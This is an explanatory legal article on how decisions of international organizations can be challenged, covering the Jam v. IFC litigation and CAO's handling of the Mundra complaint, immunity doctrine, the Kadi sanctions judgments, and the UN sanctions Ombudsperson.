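# Independent review of international organizations' decisions by courts, panels and ombudspersons

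## Why it is hard to challenge an international organization's decision

An international organization, such as the United Nations or the World Bank, is a body that states create by treaty or other agreement, with organs and powers of its own. These organizations lend money, employ staff and hire contractors, and some can also freeze a person's assets, bar a company from contracts or report a state for breaking a treaty. Most are immune from lawsuits in national courts unless they agree to be sued or an exception applies. A person or company that wants to contest a decision therefore depends on whatever independent review the organization or its member states have set up. This may be an international court, an ombudsperson who investigates complaints and recommends a remedy, or a panel that checks whether the organization followed its own rules.

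### Jam v. International Finance Corporation

A dispute over a power plant in western India went to both a complaints office and national courts. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), an arm of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, lent US$450 million to a subsidiary of Tata Power for a 4,150-megawatt coal plant at Mundra, in Gujarat. In June 2011 a fishworkers' association complained to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which handles grievances about IFC projects. According to CAO's *India* case page, the fishing families reported worsening water quality, shrinking fish stocks, blocked access to fishing and fish-drying sites, forced displacement and air pollution.

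In October 2013, CAO published findings that confirmed key elements of the complaint. IFC's checks before lending had been inadequate for the project's risks, it had given too little thought to vulnerable communities, and its later supervision had gaps. But CAO can only recommend and monitor. IFC responded with its own action plan, which relied largely on studies that the power company would commission. CAO judged the response insufficient in 2015 and again in 2017. The company repaid its loan early, in September 2018, which ended IFC's commercial leverage over it. CAO's *Third Monitoring Report* (2025) records that IFC did nothing further about the findings. CAO closed the case in October 2025, more than fourteen years after the complaint, and called the process "unsatisfactory for complainants".

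Villagers had meanwhile sued IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters, alleging negligence, nuisance and trespass among other wrongs. A district court dismissed the case in 2016 because binding precedent gave international organizations virtually absolute immunity, and an appeals court agreed. On 27 February 2019 the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to one, holding that the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives these organizations only the immunity that foreign governments have today under a 1976 statute (SCOTUSblog, *Jam v. International Finance Corp*). That immunity has exceptions, including one for commercial activity.

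That exception did not help the villagers. It applies where a suit is "based upon" commercial activity in the United States, or upon an act there connected with commercial activity elsewhere. It also covers acts abroad that are connected with commercial activity abroad and have a direct effect in the United States, but that clause was not at issue in the 2021 appeal. Courts decide what a suit is based upon by looking for the core of the complaint. In an earlier case, a traveller had bought a rail pass in the United States and was injured at an Austrian station; the Supreme Court held that her suit was based upon events in Austria. The district court ruled for IFC again in 2020, and the appeals court affirmed in July 2021. The villagers had argued that judges should look only at IFC's own conduct, which took place in Washington. Rogers and Randolph (2021), in *Jam v. International Finance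 Corporation*, rejected this because paying out the loan would not have been wrongful without the plant's operation in India. Judge Rogers limited the ruling to this complaint and said that an organization need not have committed the last harmful act itself to be sued. The Supreme Court refused a second review on 25 April 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*.

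No court decided whether IFC had been negligent. The 2019 ruling ended near-absolute immunity under the 1945 Act, but an organization that takes its decisions at headquarters and affects people abroad is still mostly immune from suit. The commercial exception would probably help even less in contesting a sanction or an inspection, since neither is commerce. The lawsuit also delayed CAO's third monitoring report on the complaint. CAO finished the report in early 2019, withheld it during the litigation, and published it only in September 2025.

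### Where immunity comes from and what it is for

The founding covenant of the League of Nations protected the League's officials and property, but not the League itself, which gained immunity from the Swiss courts through a 1926 agreement with Switzerland, its host state. Reinisch (2025), in *Third report on the settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, traces the wider move towards immunity for organizations to the UN Charter. Article 105 grants the UN the immunities "necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes", and many later founding treaties have similar clauses.

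Such a general formula leaves judges much discretion, so states made it more precise. Under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, the UN has "immunity from every form of legal process", which most lawyers read as absolute. A parallel convention covers the UN's specialized agencies, and agreements with host states add detail. National statutes, such as the American one of 1945, give these immunities effect in domestic law, sometimes for organizations that the country has not joined. Lawyers still disagree about whether an organization would have any immunity without a written text.

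Development banks are unusual because their charters generally name the courts where people may sue them instead of granting immunity from suit. The villagers from Mundra relied on such a clause to argue that IFC had waived its immunity by treaty. The appeals court rejected the argument in 2017, and the Supreme Court never considered it. Express waivers are extremely rare, according to Reinisch.

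The best argument for immunity is that it prevents member states from using their own courts to gain extra influence over an organization. UN lawyers made this argument to an American court in 1980, in a case against the Organization of American States. They argued that an international organization is a collective enterprise whose treaty fixes how much influence each member has and through which organs. If members could also act through their courts, a state would gain influence merely because the headquarters, an official or a bank account was on its territory. The lawyers described immunity as the members' "reciprocal pledge" not to use their courts this way.

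The argument is strong for a sanction or an adverse inspection report, because the courts of the state concerned would be the obvious place to undo it, but weak for an unpaid invoice. Reinisch concedes that a national judgment does not always disrupt an organization's work, since organizations sometimes sue in national courts themselves or agree to litigate there. He still recommends respecting immunity as a matter of principle, provided that private parties can get an effective remedy somewhere. The UN's reasoning does not rule out a reviewer that the members set up together, since no single state would control it.

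### Reasonable alternative means

The European Court of Human Rights set out the opposing principle in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), which is that immunity restricts a person's right of access to a court and is easier to justify if that person has "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. The Court called the existence of such means "a material factor", which is weaker than a condition, and national judges have since disagreed about how much weight to give it.

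Belgian judges took the principle furthest. In 2003 a Brussels labour court heard a staff dispute with the Western European Union, a defence organization, and examined its internal appeals commission. The commission had no provision for enforcing its judgments, no public hearings and no guarantee of publication. The organization's governing council appointed the commission's members for only two years, and complainants could not object to individual members. The court refused the organization immunity, and Belgium's highest court upheld the decision in 2009. In 2022 Austria's Constitutional Court struck down the immunity of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, because its staff had no adequate way to bring a claim.

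These cases are stricter than most. Reinisch finds that national courts generally look at the alternatives only lightly. In 2005, another Brussels court let the European Space Agency keep its immunity because the claimant could ask Belgium's representative to raise the matter diplomatically or go to the agency's ombudsman. In 2008, an English court refused to make the immunity of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, depend on any alternative. The European Court itself limited the importance of alternatives in 2013, after relatives of people murdered in the Srebrenica genocide had challenged the UN's immunity in the Dutch courts. It held that the absence of another remedy does not by itself make immunity a violation of the right to a court.

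The litigation over cholera in Haiti was a harder test of the principle, because the UN also had a treaty duty to offer redress. Section 29 of the 1946 convention requires the UN to "make provisions for appropriate modes of settlement" of contract disputes and other disputes of a private law character. Haitians who held the UN responsible for the epidemic sued in New York. They had no alternative forum, and they argued that the UN could not claim immunity while failing to perform this duty. The district court disagreed in January 2015, in *Georges v. United Nations*. The judge reasoned that section 29 might well create a legal duty, but that nothing in the convention made immunity depend on performing it, and that only an express waiver could lift the immunity. The appeals court affirmed in August 2016.

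The claimants therefore had a plausible legal right to some procedure, but nobody could order the UN to provide one. Courts elsewhere might have been more receptive. Argentina's Supreme Court once struck down an organization's immunity clause, ruling that it produced a denial of justice. But most courts leave it to the organization to fulfil its duty to provide redress. *Waite and Kennedy* has had its clearest effect on employment disputes in European countries, where the European Convention on Human Rights binds judges. It has been much less help to outsiders harmed by an organization's operations, and least help to those with claims against the UN.

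### The International Law Commission's guidelines

The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, has been working since 2022 on disputes to which international organizations are parties, with Reinisch as special rapporteur. The University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted a full set of twelve draft guidelines on first reading on 29 May 2026. This text is provisional and open to comment from governments until a second reading makes it final. The General Assembly had recommended that its legal committee begin debating the Commission's report on 26 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page.

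Under guideline 9, immunity "is to be respected", a phrase the drafters chose as a compromise between "should" and "shall". In return, under guideline 10, organizations "shall make provision for appropriate modes" of settling disputes with private parties. This echoes section 29, but Fife (2026), who chaired the drafting committee, explains in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* that the drafters deliberately dropped the restriction to disputes of a private law character. This could matter a great deal to someone on a sanctions list, whose complaint concerns an exercise of public power and would probably fall outside section 29.

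Guideline 11 of the Commission's text calls for wider access to courts or to "reasonable alternative means", a phrase from *Waite and Kennedy*. Its examples are arbitration and staff tribunals. According to Fife, the wording is also broad enough to include an ombudsperson, as long as the procedure is effective and does not amount to arbitrariness or a denial of justice. If the procedure is court-like, guideline 12 adds requirements drawn from the rule of law and human rights.

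The guidelines are all recommendations. The drafters stressed that they did not mean to oblige any organization to waive immunity. They described the central duty as one of conduct, which means that an organization must provide a way to settle disputes but need not actually settle them. If the guidelines had existed in 2015, the Haitian claimants would have had a better argument, but the court would very probably have reached the same judgment.

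### Review and its neighbours

Independent review here means that someone outside the decision-making chain examines a particular decision at an affected party's request and has to give an answer. Several other kinds of oversight look similar but serve different purposes.

Member states exercise political oversight through governing boards, assemblies and budgets. They can often reverse a decision, which most reviewers cannot. But they don't have to answer the complainant, and a government may drop a good case because it wants something else from the other members. The diplomatic approach that the Brussels court accepted as sufficient in 2005 was a form of political oversight, which is one reason to consider that judgment generous to the organization.

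Internal audit checks accounts and controls for the organization's managers and governors, and outsiders have no right to start an audit. The word "audit" can mislead, because CAO also used it for its Mundra investigation, which affected people had started and which concerned compliance with environmental and social policy. Since 2021 CAO has used the word "investigation" instead.

A claim for compensation can succeed while the decision stays in force. The Mundra and Haiti suits both sought to hold an organization liable for damage, but a person whose bank account is frozen wants the freeze lifted. Reinisch separates contract and injury disputes from those that question an organization's public authority, and he notes that some regional courts can annul acts in disputes of the second kind. In the European Union, the grounds for annulment are lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural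 requirement, infringement of the treaties or of rules made under them, and misuse of powers. The best-known example is the Kadi litigation over frozen assets.

### Six features of a review model

Review bodies differ so much that their names are a poor guide to what they do. Six features allow a comparison.

Rules on standing, the right to bring a case, often exclude the people with most at stake. Organizations regularly provide arbitration for contractors and tribunals for staff, but neither is open to a villager living near a plant they financed. A challenge also depends on the evidence the reviewer sees, including any closed evidence, which is material the affected party may not see, such as intelligence or trade secrets. The standard of review sets how closely the reviewer looks, from checking only for arbitrariness to deciding the whole case afresh. The reviewer's finding may bind the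 organization, stand unless a political body overrules it, or be only advisory.

The harm done by a slow review depends on whether the challenge has suspensive effect, meaning that the decision is not carried out while the challenge is pending. A two-year review is tolerable if the decision is suspended, but may be worthless otherwise. Finally, who appoints and pays the reviewer can affect its independence. At the time of the Mundra audit, CAO reported to the president of the World Bank Group, according to CAO's *Audit Report C-I-R6-Y12-F160*. It now reports to the boards of the institutions whose projects it reviews.

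On these features, CAO's handling of the Mundra complaint looks like this:

| Feature | CAO and the Mundra loan |
|---|---|
| Who may complain | People whom IFC projects affect; here, a fishworkers' association and later the residents of a nearby village |
| What evidence the reviewer sees | Project documents, interviews with IFC, the company and the complainants, and site visits; India did not grant the permission that CAO sought for visits in 2017 and 2018 |
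| How closely it looks | Whether IFC followed its own environmental and social policies, as distinct from whether the loan was right |
| What its finding does | Recommends and monitors; IFC wrote the action plan |
| How long it takes, and whether the measure waits | 28 months to a published finding and over 14 years to closure; the plant began operating in 2013, the year of the finding |
| Who appoints and pays the reviewer | An office within the World Bank Group, now reporting to the boards of IFC and its sister agency for investment guarantees |

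## The Kadi judgments and review of UN sanctions by an outside court

The UN Security Council relies on states to freeze bank accounts on its orders, so a court with no authority over the UN may still have authority over the measures that carry out those orders. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN listed in 2001 as an associate of Osama bin Laden, challenged the measures against him in the courts of the European Union. He won in 2008, 2010 and 2013, and in the 2013 judgment the judges set out in detail what evidence a listing needs.

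### From a Security Council resolution to a frozen account

Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council order sanctions in response to a threat to international peace, and Article 25 obliges UN members to carry them out. In Resolution 1267 of 1999 and later resolutions, the Council used this power to impose targeted sanctions, such as asset freezes and travel bans, on named people or entities instead of a whole country. A committee of all the Council's members decides who goes on the sanctions list. The sanctions first targeted the Taliban, and the Council later extended them to bin Laden, al-Qaeda and their associates.

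A state starts the listing process by proposing a name to the committee. Since 2006 the state has had to submit a "statement of case" with as much detail as possible and mark the parts that may become public. Since 2008 the committee has used those parts to publish a statement of reasons on its website. The remaining information, often intelligence, stays with the committee or the state that proposed the name.

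The EU then copies the name into its own law. In Kadi's case, that law was Regulation 881/2002, which froze the funds of everyone named in its annex. The European Commission, the EU's executive, updated the annex whenever the committee changed its list. Banks throughout the EU must obey a regulation without any further national law. A listed person could still draw on frozen money for food, rent, medicine and similar needs if the national authorities agreed and the committee did not object.

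The Commission usually knew very little about the people it listed. The UN's resolutions did not require the committee to send the EU anything beyond the statement of reasons, as the European Court of Justice noted in *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013).

### Kadi's two listings and four judgments

The US Treasury designated Kadi a global terrorist on 12 October 2001. The UN committee listed him on 17 October at the request of the United States, and the Commission added him to the EU's list two days later. He sued in December, arguing that nobody had given him a hearing, that the freeze interfered disproportionately with his property, and that he had no effective judicial review.

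The EU's lower court, now called the General Court, dismissed Kadi's case on 21 September 2005. It reasoned that the EU had no discretion in carrying out the Security Council's resolution, so reviewing the regulation would mean reviewing the resolution. It checked only for breaches of peremptory norms (*jus cogens*), the rules, such as the ban on torture, that bind all states and the UN and allow no exceptions, and it found none. It declined to examine the facts and evidence behind the listing, and held that the resulting gap in his judicial protection did not violate a peremptory norm.

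The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed this on 3 September 2008, in a judgment that also covered a foundation called Al Barakaat. The *September 2008 ECJ Decision in Kadi* (2008) requires EU judges to ensure "in principle the full review" of every EU measure against fundamental rights, including measures that carry out UN resolutions. The EU did not have to warn Kadi before it first froze his money, since he could then have moved it, but it had to tell him the grounds as soon as possible afterwards and never did. The EU Council, made up of member states' ministers, had also maintained that judges could not examine the evidence against him, and had given them none. The judges therefore could not review the listing, and held that this too breached his right to a remedy.

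The court annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and Al Barakaat, but kept it in force against them for up to three months. Immediate annulment would have let them put their money out of reach before the EU could adopt a new measure. The judges had also found only that the procedure was unfair, and said the freeze might still prove justified.

The UN committee released a statement of reasons within seven weeks of the judgment. The Commission sent it to Kadi on 22 October 2008 and gave him until 10 November to comment. He disputed every allegation, asked for the evidence, and enclosed documents to show that Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had dropped their criminal cases against him. The Commission had no evidence to give him, because it had received only the statement of reasons. On 28 November it relisted him in a new regulation, which took effect on 3 December, exactly three months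 after the judgment. It replied to his comments on 8 December.

Kadi sued again in February 2009, and the General Court annulled the new regulation on 30 September 2010. It found that the Commission had respected his rights of defence only superficially, because it believed it was bound by the committee's findings and never considered questioning them. The judges also asked whether a freeze that had lasted nearly ten years was still a temporary precaution. The Commission, the EU Council and the United Kingdom appealed, and thirteen other member states supported them.

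The UN committee removed Kadi from its list on 5 October 2012, while the appeal was pending. It had first considered a report by the UN Ombudsperson, an office the Security Council created in 2009 to examine delisting requests. *Opinion of Advocate General Bot* (Bot, 2013) records that the EU then deleted Kadi's name as well. The Court of Justice still ruled on the appeal and dismissed it on 18 July 2013.

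None of these victories released Kadi's money while he was on the UN list. The 2008 judgment preserved the freeze until the Commission could renew it, and under the court's statute the annulment of a regulation takes effect only once any appeal has failed. By the time of the final judgment, he had been off both lists for nine months. Annulment still had some value because it means that, in law, the listing never existed. The Court of Justice thought this could restore a person's reputation or serve as a form of reparation.

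### The standard of review in the 2013 judgment

The European Court of Justice held that before the EU authority decides to keep someone on the list, it must disclose at least the UN committee's statement of reasons, let the person respond, and examine "carefully and impartially" whether the reasons are well founded. If the response raises doubts, the authority has to consider asking the committee, and through it the state that proposed the name, for more information. When a person is first listed, the authority can freeze their assets before it discloses the reasons and lets them respond.

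If the person goes to court, the judges check that the authority had the power to act, followed these steps and gave sufficiently detailed and specific reasons. They must also verify the factual allegations to ensure that the decision has a "sufficiently solid factual basis". At least one reason that could support the listing by itself must be substantiated.

The EU authority bears the burden of proof, and the listed person does not have to prove a negative. The authority need not produce everything behind the UN committee's statement, but what it produces must support the reasons. The judges can ask it for more. If it cannot comply, they base their decision on the statement of reasons, the person's comments and evidence, and the authority's reply. They disregard any reason that this material does not support.

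Because an asset freeze is preventive, a listing stands if a single allegation is specific, substantiated and serious enough to justify the measure, even if every other allegation fails. The allegation may be a suspicion, provided that the suspicion is justified. The test is therefore easier to meet than the standard for a criminal conviction, and an authority with real evidence on one point should usually win.

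The authority cannot withhold evidence from the court on grounds of secrecy. The judges examine the evidence and decide whether security or international relations prevent its disclosure to the listed person. If neither reason does, the authority can disclose all or part of the evidence or keep it secret. The judges ignore whatever it keeps secret and rule on the rest.

If keeping the evidence secret is justified, the judges may still consider it, but they must balance the need for secrecy against the person's right to answer the evidence. They might, for example, have the authority disclose a summary. They must also assess how far the person's inability to challenge the evidence weakens it.

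This procedure was of no use in Kadi's case, because the EU had no closed evidence about him. The General Court had treated the failure to disclose the underlying evidence as a violation in itself. The Court of Justice called that an error of law, since the Commission could not disclose what it did not have. But it also held that a listing cannot rest on a reason the authority is unable to substantiate, whoever holds the evidence. The result for the Commission is much the same, because a state that wants the EU to keep someone's assets frozen has to share some of its evidence, at least once that person has given a detailed answer.

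### Why each allegation against Kadi failed

The General Court had found all five allegations in the UN committee's statement too vague to answer. The Court of Justice examined them one by one and agreed about only one. The allegation was that companies Kadi owned in Albania had passed money to extremists or let extremists control their funds, and that bin Laden had provided working capital for four or five of the companies. The statement did not name the companies or the extremists, and gave no dates.

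The most important allegation concerned the Muwafaq Foundation, a charity Kadi had helped to found. According to the UN committee, it had operated under a predecessor of al-Qaeda and had joined al-Qaeda in 2001. Kadi acknowledged his role in the charity but denied the links, and he supplied documents to show that it had stopped operating by 1998. The Commission replied that an inactive organization still exists in law and could therefore have joined al-Qaeda. The judges noted that nobody had produced evidence of the links. Without them, Kadi's position in the foundation could not justify a freeze.

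Kadi also admitted that in 1992 he had hired a man named Al-Ayadi to run the foundation's European offices, on the recommendation of a man named Julaidan. The committee alleged that both were associates of bin Laden. Kadi answered that he had no reason to suspect them in 1992, and that the UN had listed them only in 2001 and 2002. The court accepted that this material might have been enough in 2002, when the EU carried his name over from an earlier regulation into Regulation 881/2002, but found that it was not enough to keep him on the list in 2008, sixteen years after the hiring. A listing that was lawful at first can therefore become unlawful if nobody updates the case for it.

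Another allegation was that the foundation had supported a battalion of fighters in Bosnia. It rested on a statement that the leader of an Islamist group had reportedly made in 1995. Kadi said that he did not know the man. The judges had no evidence they could use to check whether the leader had made the statement or whether it was true.

The last reason given for listing Kadi was that he had been a major shareholder in a Sarajevo bank where planning sessions for an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia "may have taken place". The General Court had thought this wording too tentative for Kadi to answer. The Court of Justice disagreed, because a listing may rest on suspicion. Kadi had produced auditors' reports on the bank that did not suggest involvement in terrorism, and had pointed out that the Saudi authorities had never questioned him about a plot. The Commission had produced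 no evidence that the sessions took place.

The court found that one allegation was too vague and that the EU had not substantiated the others in the face of a detailed rebuttal, but it did not find that the allegations were false.

### The argument for outside review and the objections to it

The case for letting an EU court test a UN listing depends on four claims, and governments disputed all of them.

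In 2008 the European Court of Justice said that it was reviewing only the EU's regulation, and accepted that it could not review a Security Council resolution, even for compliance with peremptory norms. It said that annulling a regulation would not affect the resolution's primacy in international law. It added that the UN Charter lets each member choose how to give effect to resolutions in its own legal system, which may therefore include judicial review.

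The EU Council objected that the EU courts were in effect reviewing the Security Council's decisions. The General Court had partly conceded this in 2010, when it wrote that effective review had to extend indirectly to the UN committee's assessments and the evidence behind them. Kadi replied that the judges were only ensuring that the EU carried out the UN resolution in a way compatible with the EU's own principles.

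The legal distinction is sound, since Kadi stayed on the UN list until the committee removed him, but it does not prevent a conflict. If the judges annul a freeze while the UN listing stands, EU member states must break either EU law or their duty to the UN. The court avoided that outcome in 2008 by keeping the freeze in force, and by 2013 the UN had already delisted him.

A second objection relied on Article 103 of the UN Charter, under which members' Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under any other international agreement. Because the EU is founded on treaties, the United Kingdom argued that EU law, including its constitutional principles, could not be grounds for challenging a measure that a state needed in order to meet its Chapter VII obligations.

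The court based its answer on EU law. It acknowledged that the EU treaties let member states depart from some rules, such as those on trade, to meet other international obligations, but held that the treaties did not permit any departure from fundamental rights. Even if the UN Charter bound the EU in the same way as the EU's own agreements, it would rank above ordinary regulations but below the treaties and the rights they protect.

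This reasoning is enough for an EU judge, but it would not persuade a lawyer for the UN, because Article 103 of the UN Charter has no exception for an organization that regards its founding treaty as a constitution. Only courts whose own basic law ranks above other treaties can reason this way.

Yves Bot, the Advocate General in the 2013 appeal, made the most developed case for deference. An Advocate General is an independent member of the court who proposes a solution that the judges are free to reject. Bot agreed that the regulation was open to review, but he thought judges should be strict only about procedure, checking whether the person received adequate reasons and whether the Commission properly considered the person's reply. On the facts, their legal classification and the proportionality of the freeze, he thought judges should intervene only for a manifest error.

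Bot argued that prevention has to begin early, with people on the fringes of any crime, and may need to last as long as the threat. The Security Council has the main responsibility for peace, and its choice of whom to list also reflects strategic judgments about which groups and regions are most dangerous. The General Court had borrowed its strict standard of review from cases about the EU's own terrorist list, which rests on decisions by national authorities. Bot thought this standard did not suit a UN list, for which the EU institutions were never meant to have the evidence. He also warned that states might give the UN committee less intelligence if the committee had to share it with the EU.

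Advocate General Bot would have upheld Kadi's listing, but the Court of Justice disagreed. It noted that an asset freeze seriously disrupts a person's work and family life and exposes them to public suspicion, and that only a review of the facts could balance this harm against the needs of security.

Bot is persuasive on the political part of a listing, since judges are badly placed to decide which organizations threaten the world most. But whether planning meetings took place in a particular bank is a question of fact, and his test would have given Kadi little protection on such questions. The judges would have presumed that the UN committee's facts were correct, and Kadi would have had to show a manifest error in them without seeing the evidence. The warning about intelligence is harder to dismiss, because a state can still refuse to share secrets with a court even though closed hearings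 reduce the risk.

### Equivalent protection and the UN Ombudsperson

The remaining claim was that nobody else provided adequate review. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled in *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005) that a state which merely carries out its duties to an international organization is presumed to respect human rights if the organization protects them in an equivalent way. The Commission made a similar argument to the Court of Justice in 2008, saying that EU judges should not interfere as long as the UN gave listed people an acceptable opportunity to be heard.

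The judges readily rejected this argument for the procedure that existed in 2008. A listed person could send a delisting request to a UN "focal point" but could not take part in the review. Only the government of their country of residence or nationality could make observations. The UN committee did not have to disclose its reasons or evidence, even when it refused a request, and any member could veto a delisting.

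By 2013 the Ombudsperson was in place, and her recommendation to delist took effect unless the committee agreed unanimously to reject it or referred the case to the Security Council. The appealing governments called this a decisive change, and Advocate General Bot thought the procedure was no longer purely diplomatic. The Court of Justice replied in one sentence that, despite the improvements, the UN's procedures did not guarantee effective judicial protection. It relied on a similar finding by the European Court of Human Rights from the year before.

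Kadi's submissions set out what was missing, though the judgment does not. He said that a listed person got no detailed reasons or evidence and had no hearing before the UN committee that took the decision. The Ombudsperson could not compel states to give her information, and a permanent member of the Security Council could veto a case that the committee referred to the Council.

The court's definition of effective judicial protection may matter more. It said that a listed person must be able to obtain a judgment that declares the listing unlawful and erases it retroactively. An ombudsperson who makes recommendations cannot issue such a judgment, however independent and well informed. The court did not say whether it would defer to a UN tribunal with that power. In 2008 it had stressed the defects of the UN procedure, but had also said that such a procedure could not give EU measures general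 immunity from review.

Kadi came off the list through the Ombudsperson's procedure, which the court found inadequate. According to Bot, the Ombudsperson acknowledged that the 2008 judgment in his case had led to the creation of her office. The Charity & Security Network's *Timeline of Kadi Litigation in the EU and U.S.* likewise describes the office as partly a response to the EU rulings. The clearest effect of outside review in this case was probably that it led the UN to improve its own review procedure.

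### Nada and Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland

Switzerland is outside the EU, but it must comply with the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints under that treaty, has twice ruled against Switzerland over UN sanctions listings.

Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman, lived in Campione d'Italia, a small Italian enclave in Switzerland. After the UN listed him in 2001, Switzerland barred him from entering or crossing its territory, so he could not leave Campione even to visit the rest of Italy. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation of him in May 2005. Switzerland did not dispute an allegation that it had waited until September 2009 to tell the UN committee about the closure.

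In September 2012, in Nada v. Switzerland, the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated Youssef Nada's right to private and family life. It held that Switzerland had "limited but nevertheless real" latitude in applying the UN resolution and had not done enough to adapt the travel ban to his age, his health and the location of his home. This let the court avoid deciding whether the UN Charter outranks the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges did not ask whether his listing was arbitrary or supported by evidence.

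Judges Bratza, Nicolaou and Yudkivska (2012) agreed with the result but doubted this reasoning in their *Joint Concurring Opinion*, because they could find no such latitude in the resolutions. Their doubt is reasonable, since the resolution expressly required states to keep listed people out. The approach also helps only where a state can soften a sanction without disobeying the UN, which is much harder with an asset freeze.

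The case of Khalaf Al-Dulimi, an Iraqi citizen, was more similar to Kadi's. Switzerland froze his assets and those of his company in 2004 under a resolution aimed at Iraq's former government, and in 2006 it ordered the assets confiscated for transfer to Iraq. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court rejected his appeals in 2008. According to the Swiss government's *Switzerland breached European Convention in Al-Dulimi case*, the judges ruled that UN sanctions took precedence over everything except peremptory norms. The EU's lower court had taken essentially the same position in 2005.

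The Strasbourg court ruled in his favour in June 2016, by fifteen votes to two, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *ECHR finding that UN sanctions in Switzerland incompatible with international human rights*. It held that the Swiss authorities should have made sure the listings were not arbitrary before acting on them. The Swiss court had only checked that the names were on the UN list, European Sanctions reported in *ECHR says Switzerland sanctions violated right to fair hearing* (2016).

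A check for arbitrariness is less strict than the EU's test. A listing based on some evidence may pass it even if an EU judge would find the evidence too weak to substantiate any of the reasons for the listing. The lower standard is easier to reconcile with the Security Council's authority, but it might not have helped Kadi, because four of the five allegations against him were specific and plausible on their face.

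### Kadi's defeat in the United States

Kadi also challenged his American designation, but in March 2012 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the Treasury's 2004 decision to keep him on its list (*Kadi v. Geithner*). The Treasury needed only a "reason to believe" that he had supported terrorists. The judge asked whether its decision was arbitrary or capricious, and described this review as highly deferential where national security is at stake.

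The judge also saw far more material than the European judges had. The public record ran to more than 2,800 pages, much of it from Kadi, and the judge read a classified file that Kadi could not see. He allowed the Treasury to rely on hearsay and newspaper articles. He refused to consider later foreign decisions in Kadi's favour because they were not in the record when the Treasury decided.

Some of the public material went well beyond the UN committee's statement of reasons. Kadi acknowledged, for example, that in 1998 he had transferred $1.25 million to Julaidan's personal account. He said the money was for university housing in Yemen and gave the Treasury a table to show where it had gone. The judge noticed that the table left $100,000 unaccounted for, and he thought the Treasury could reasonably disbelieve Kadi's explanation. He concluded that the whole record, including the classified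 part, contained substantial evidence that Kadi had financed terrorists, which Kadi denied throughout.

The judge acknowledged that being unable to see the classified file put Kadi at a disadvantage, but held that the law allowed this. He also rejected the constitutional claims. The Charity & Security Network reports that he left open whether Kadi had enough ties to the United States to have a right to due process, because the Treasury's procedure would have satisfied that right anyway. Kadi appealed but withdrew the appeal in July 2012, according to *Kadi Voluntarily Dismisses Sanctions Appeal* (Bennett, 2012).

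The American and European rulings are compatible. The American judge decided that the Treasury could reasonably believe the allegations in 2004, and the European judges decided that the EU had not substantiated them for a listing in 2008. The courts applied different standards to different evidence. The United States had proposed the UN listing and held a large file on Kadi, but the EU had to defend the listing with a statement a few paragraphs long. Stricter review does not by itself bring a court closer to the truth if the state with the evidence is not a party to the case.

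### The six features of the Kadi model

Under the EU treaties, the governments of the member states appoint the judges of the EU's courts by common accord, for renewable six-year terms. The UN has no role in choosing them. This makes the courts independent of the Security Council, though several of those governments also sit on the Council and help decide who goes on its sanctions list.

| Feature | EU courts and the UN sanctions list |
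|---|---|
| Who may complain | A person or entity named in the EU regulation; the case is against the EU institutions and not the UN |
| What evidence the reviewer sees | Whatever the EU authority can produce, including closed evidence; for Kadi, only the UN committee's statement of reasons, his own evidence and the Commission's reply |
| How closely it looks | Full review of procedure and facts; at least one sufficient reason must be substantiated, and the EU authority bears the burden of proof |
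| What its finding does | Annuls the EU measure retroactively; the UN listing stands, and the EU can relist on better grounds |
| How long it takes, and whether the measure waits | 11 years and 7 months from the first suit to the final judgment, across two cases; no suspensive effect, and the freeze lasted until the UN delisted Kadi after almost 11 years |
| Who appoints and pays the reviewer | EU member states appoint the judges; the EU budget pays them |

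## The UN sanctions Ombudsperson and recommendations that stand unless overruled

The UN Ombudsperson handles requests from people and entities to be removed from the sanctions list for al-Qaeda and ISIL (Da'esh, or Islamic State). The Ombudsperson can only make recommendations, but since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the sanctions committee or the Security Council stops it. Kadi had already been removed from the list through the Ombudsperson's office when the European Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that UN procedures did not protect listed people effectively.

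### Delisting before the Ombudsperson

For several years after 1999, a person on the list could not apply to the UN for removal. Under the committee's 2002 guidelines, they had to ask the government of the country where they lived or held citizenship to request their removal, and it could refuse. If it agreed, it first had to consult the state that had proposed the name. It then took the request to the committee, where an objection from any of the fifteen members kept the listing in place. A dissident whose own government had asked for the listing might have had no one to make the request.

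The focal point set up in 2006 accepted requests from listed people, but it only passed them to governments. Resolution 1904, which the Security Council adopted in December 2009, created an Ombudsperson who had to look into each request. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, took up the post in 2010. At first she could collect information, question the petitioner and set out the main arguments for the committee, but she could not recommend an outcome, and a single committee member could still block a delisting. Resolution 1989 of June 2011 gave her the power to make recommendations, which would stand unless overruled. On the same day the Council moved the Taliban to a separate list, and people on that list cannot apply to the Ombudsperson.

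### A petition under resolution 2734

The Security Council last renewed the office's mandate in June 2024, in resolution 2734, which also sets out the procedure. Most public information about recent cases comes from Richard Malanjum, a former Chief Justice of Malaysia. He became Ombudsperson in January 2022, according to European Sanctions' *New UN ISIL & Al-Qaida sanctions Ombudsperson appointed* (2022).

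A petition needs no special form, but it has to come from the listed person, not from a government on their behalf. The Ombudsperson returns a repeat request that contains nothing new. Otherwise he sends the petition to the committee and asks for information and supporting documents from the committee's members, the states that proposed the name, the petitioner's states of nationality and residence, and other relevant states. A team of experts that monitors the sanctions for the committee also contributes information. The states have four months to answer, and the Ombudsperson can add two more. He can also shorten this period if the states that proposed the name do not oppose delisting.

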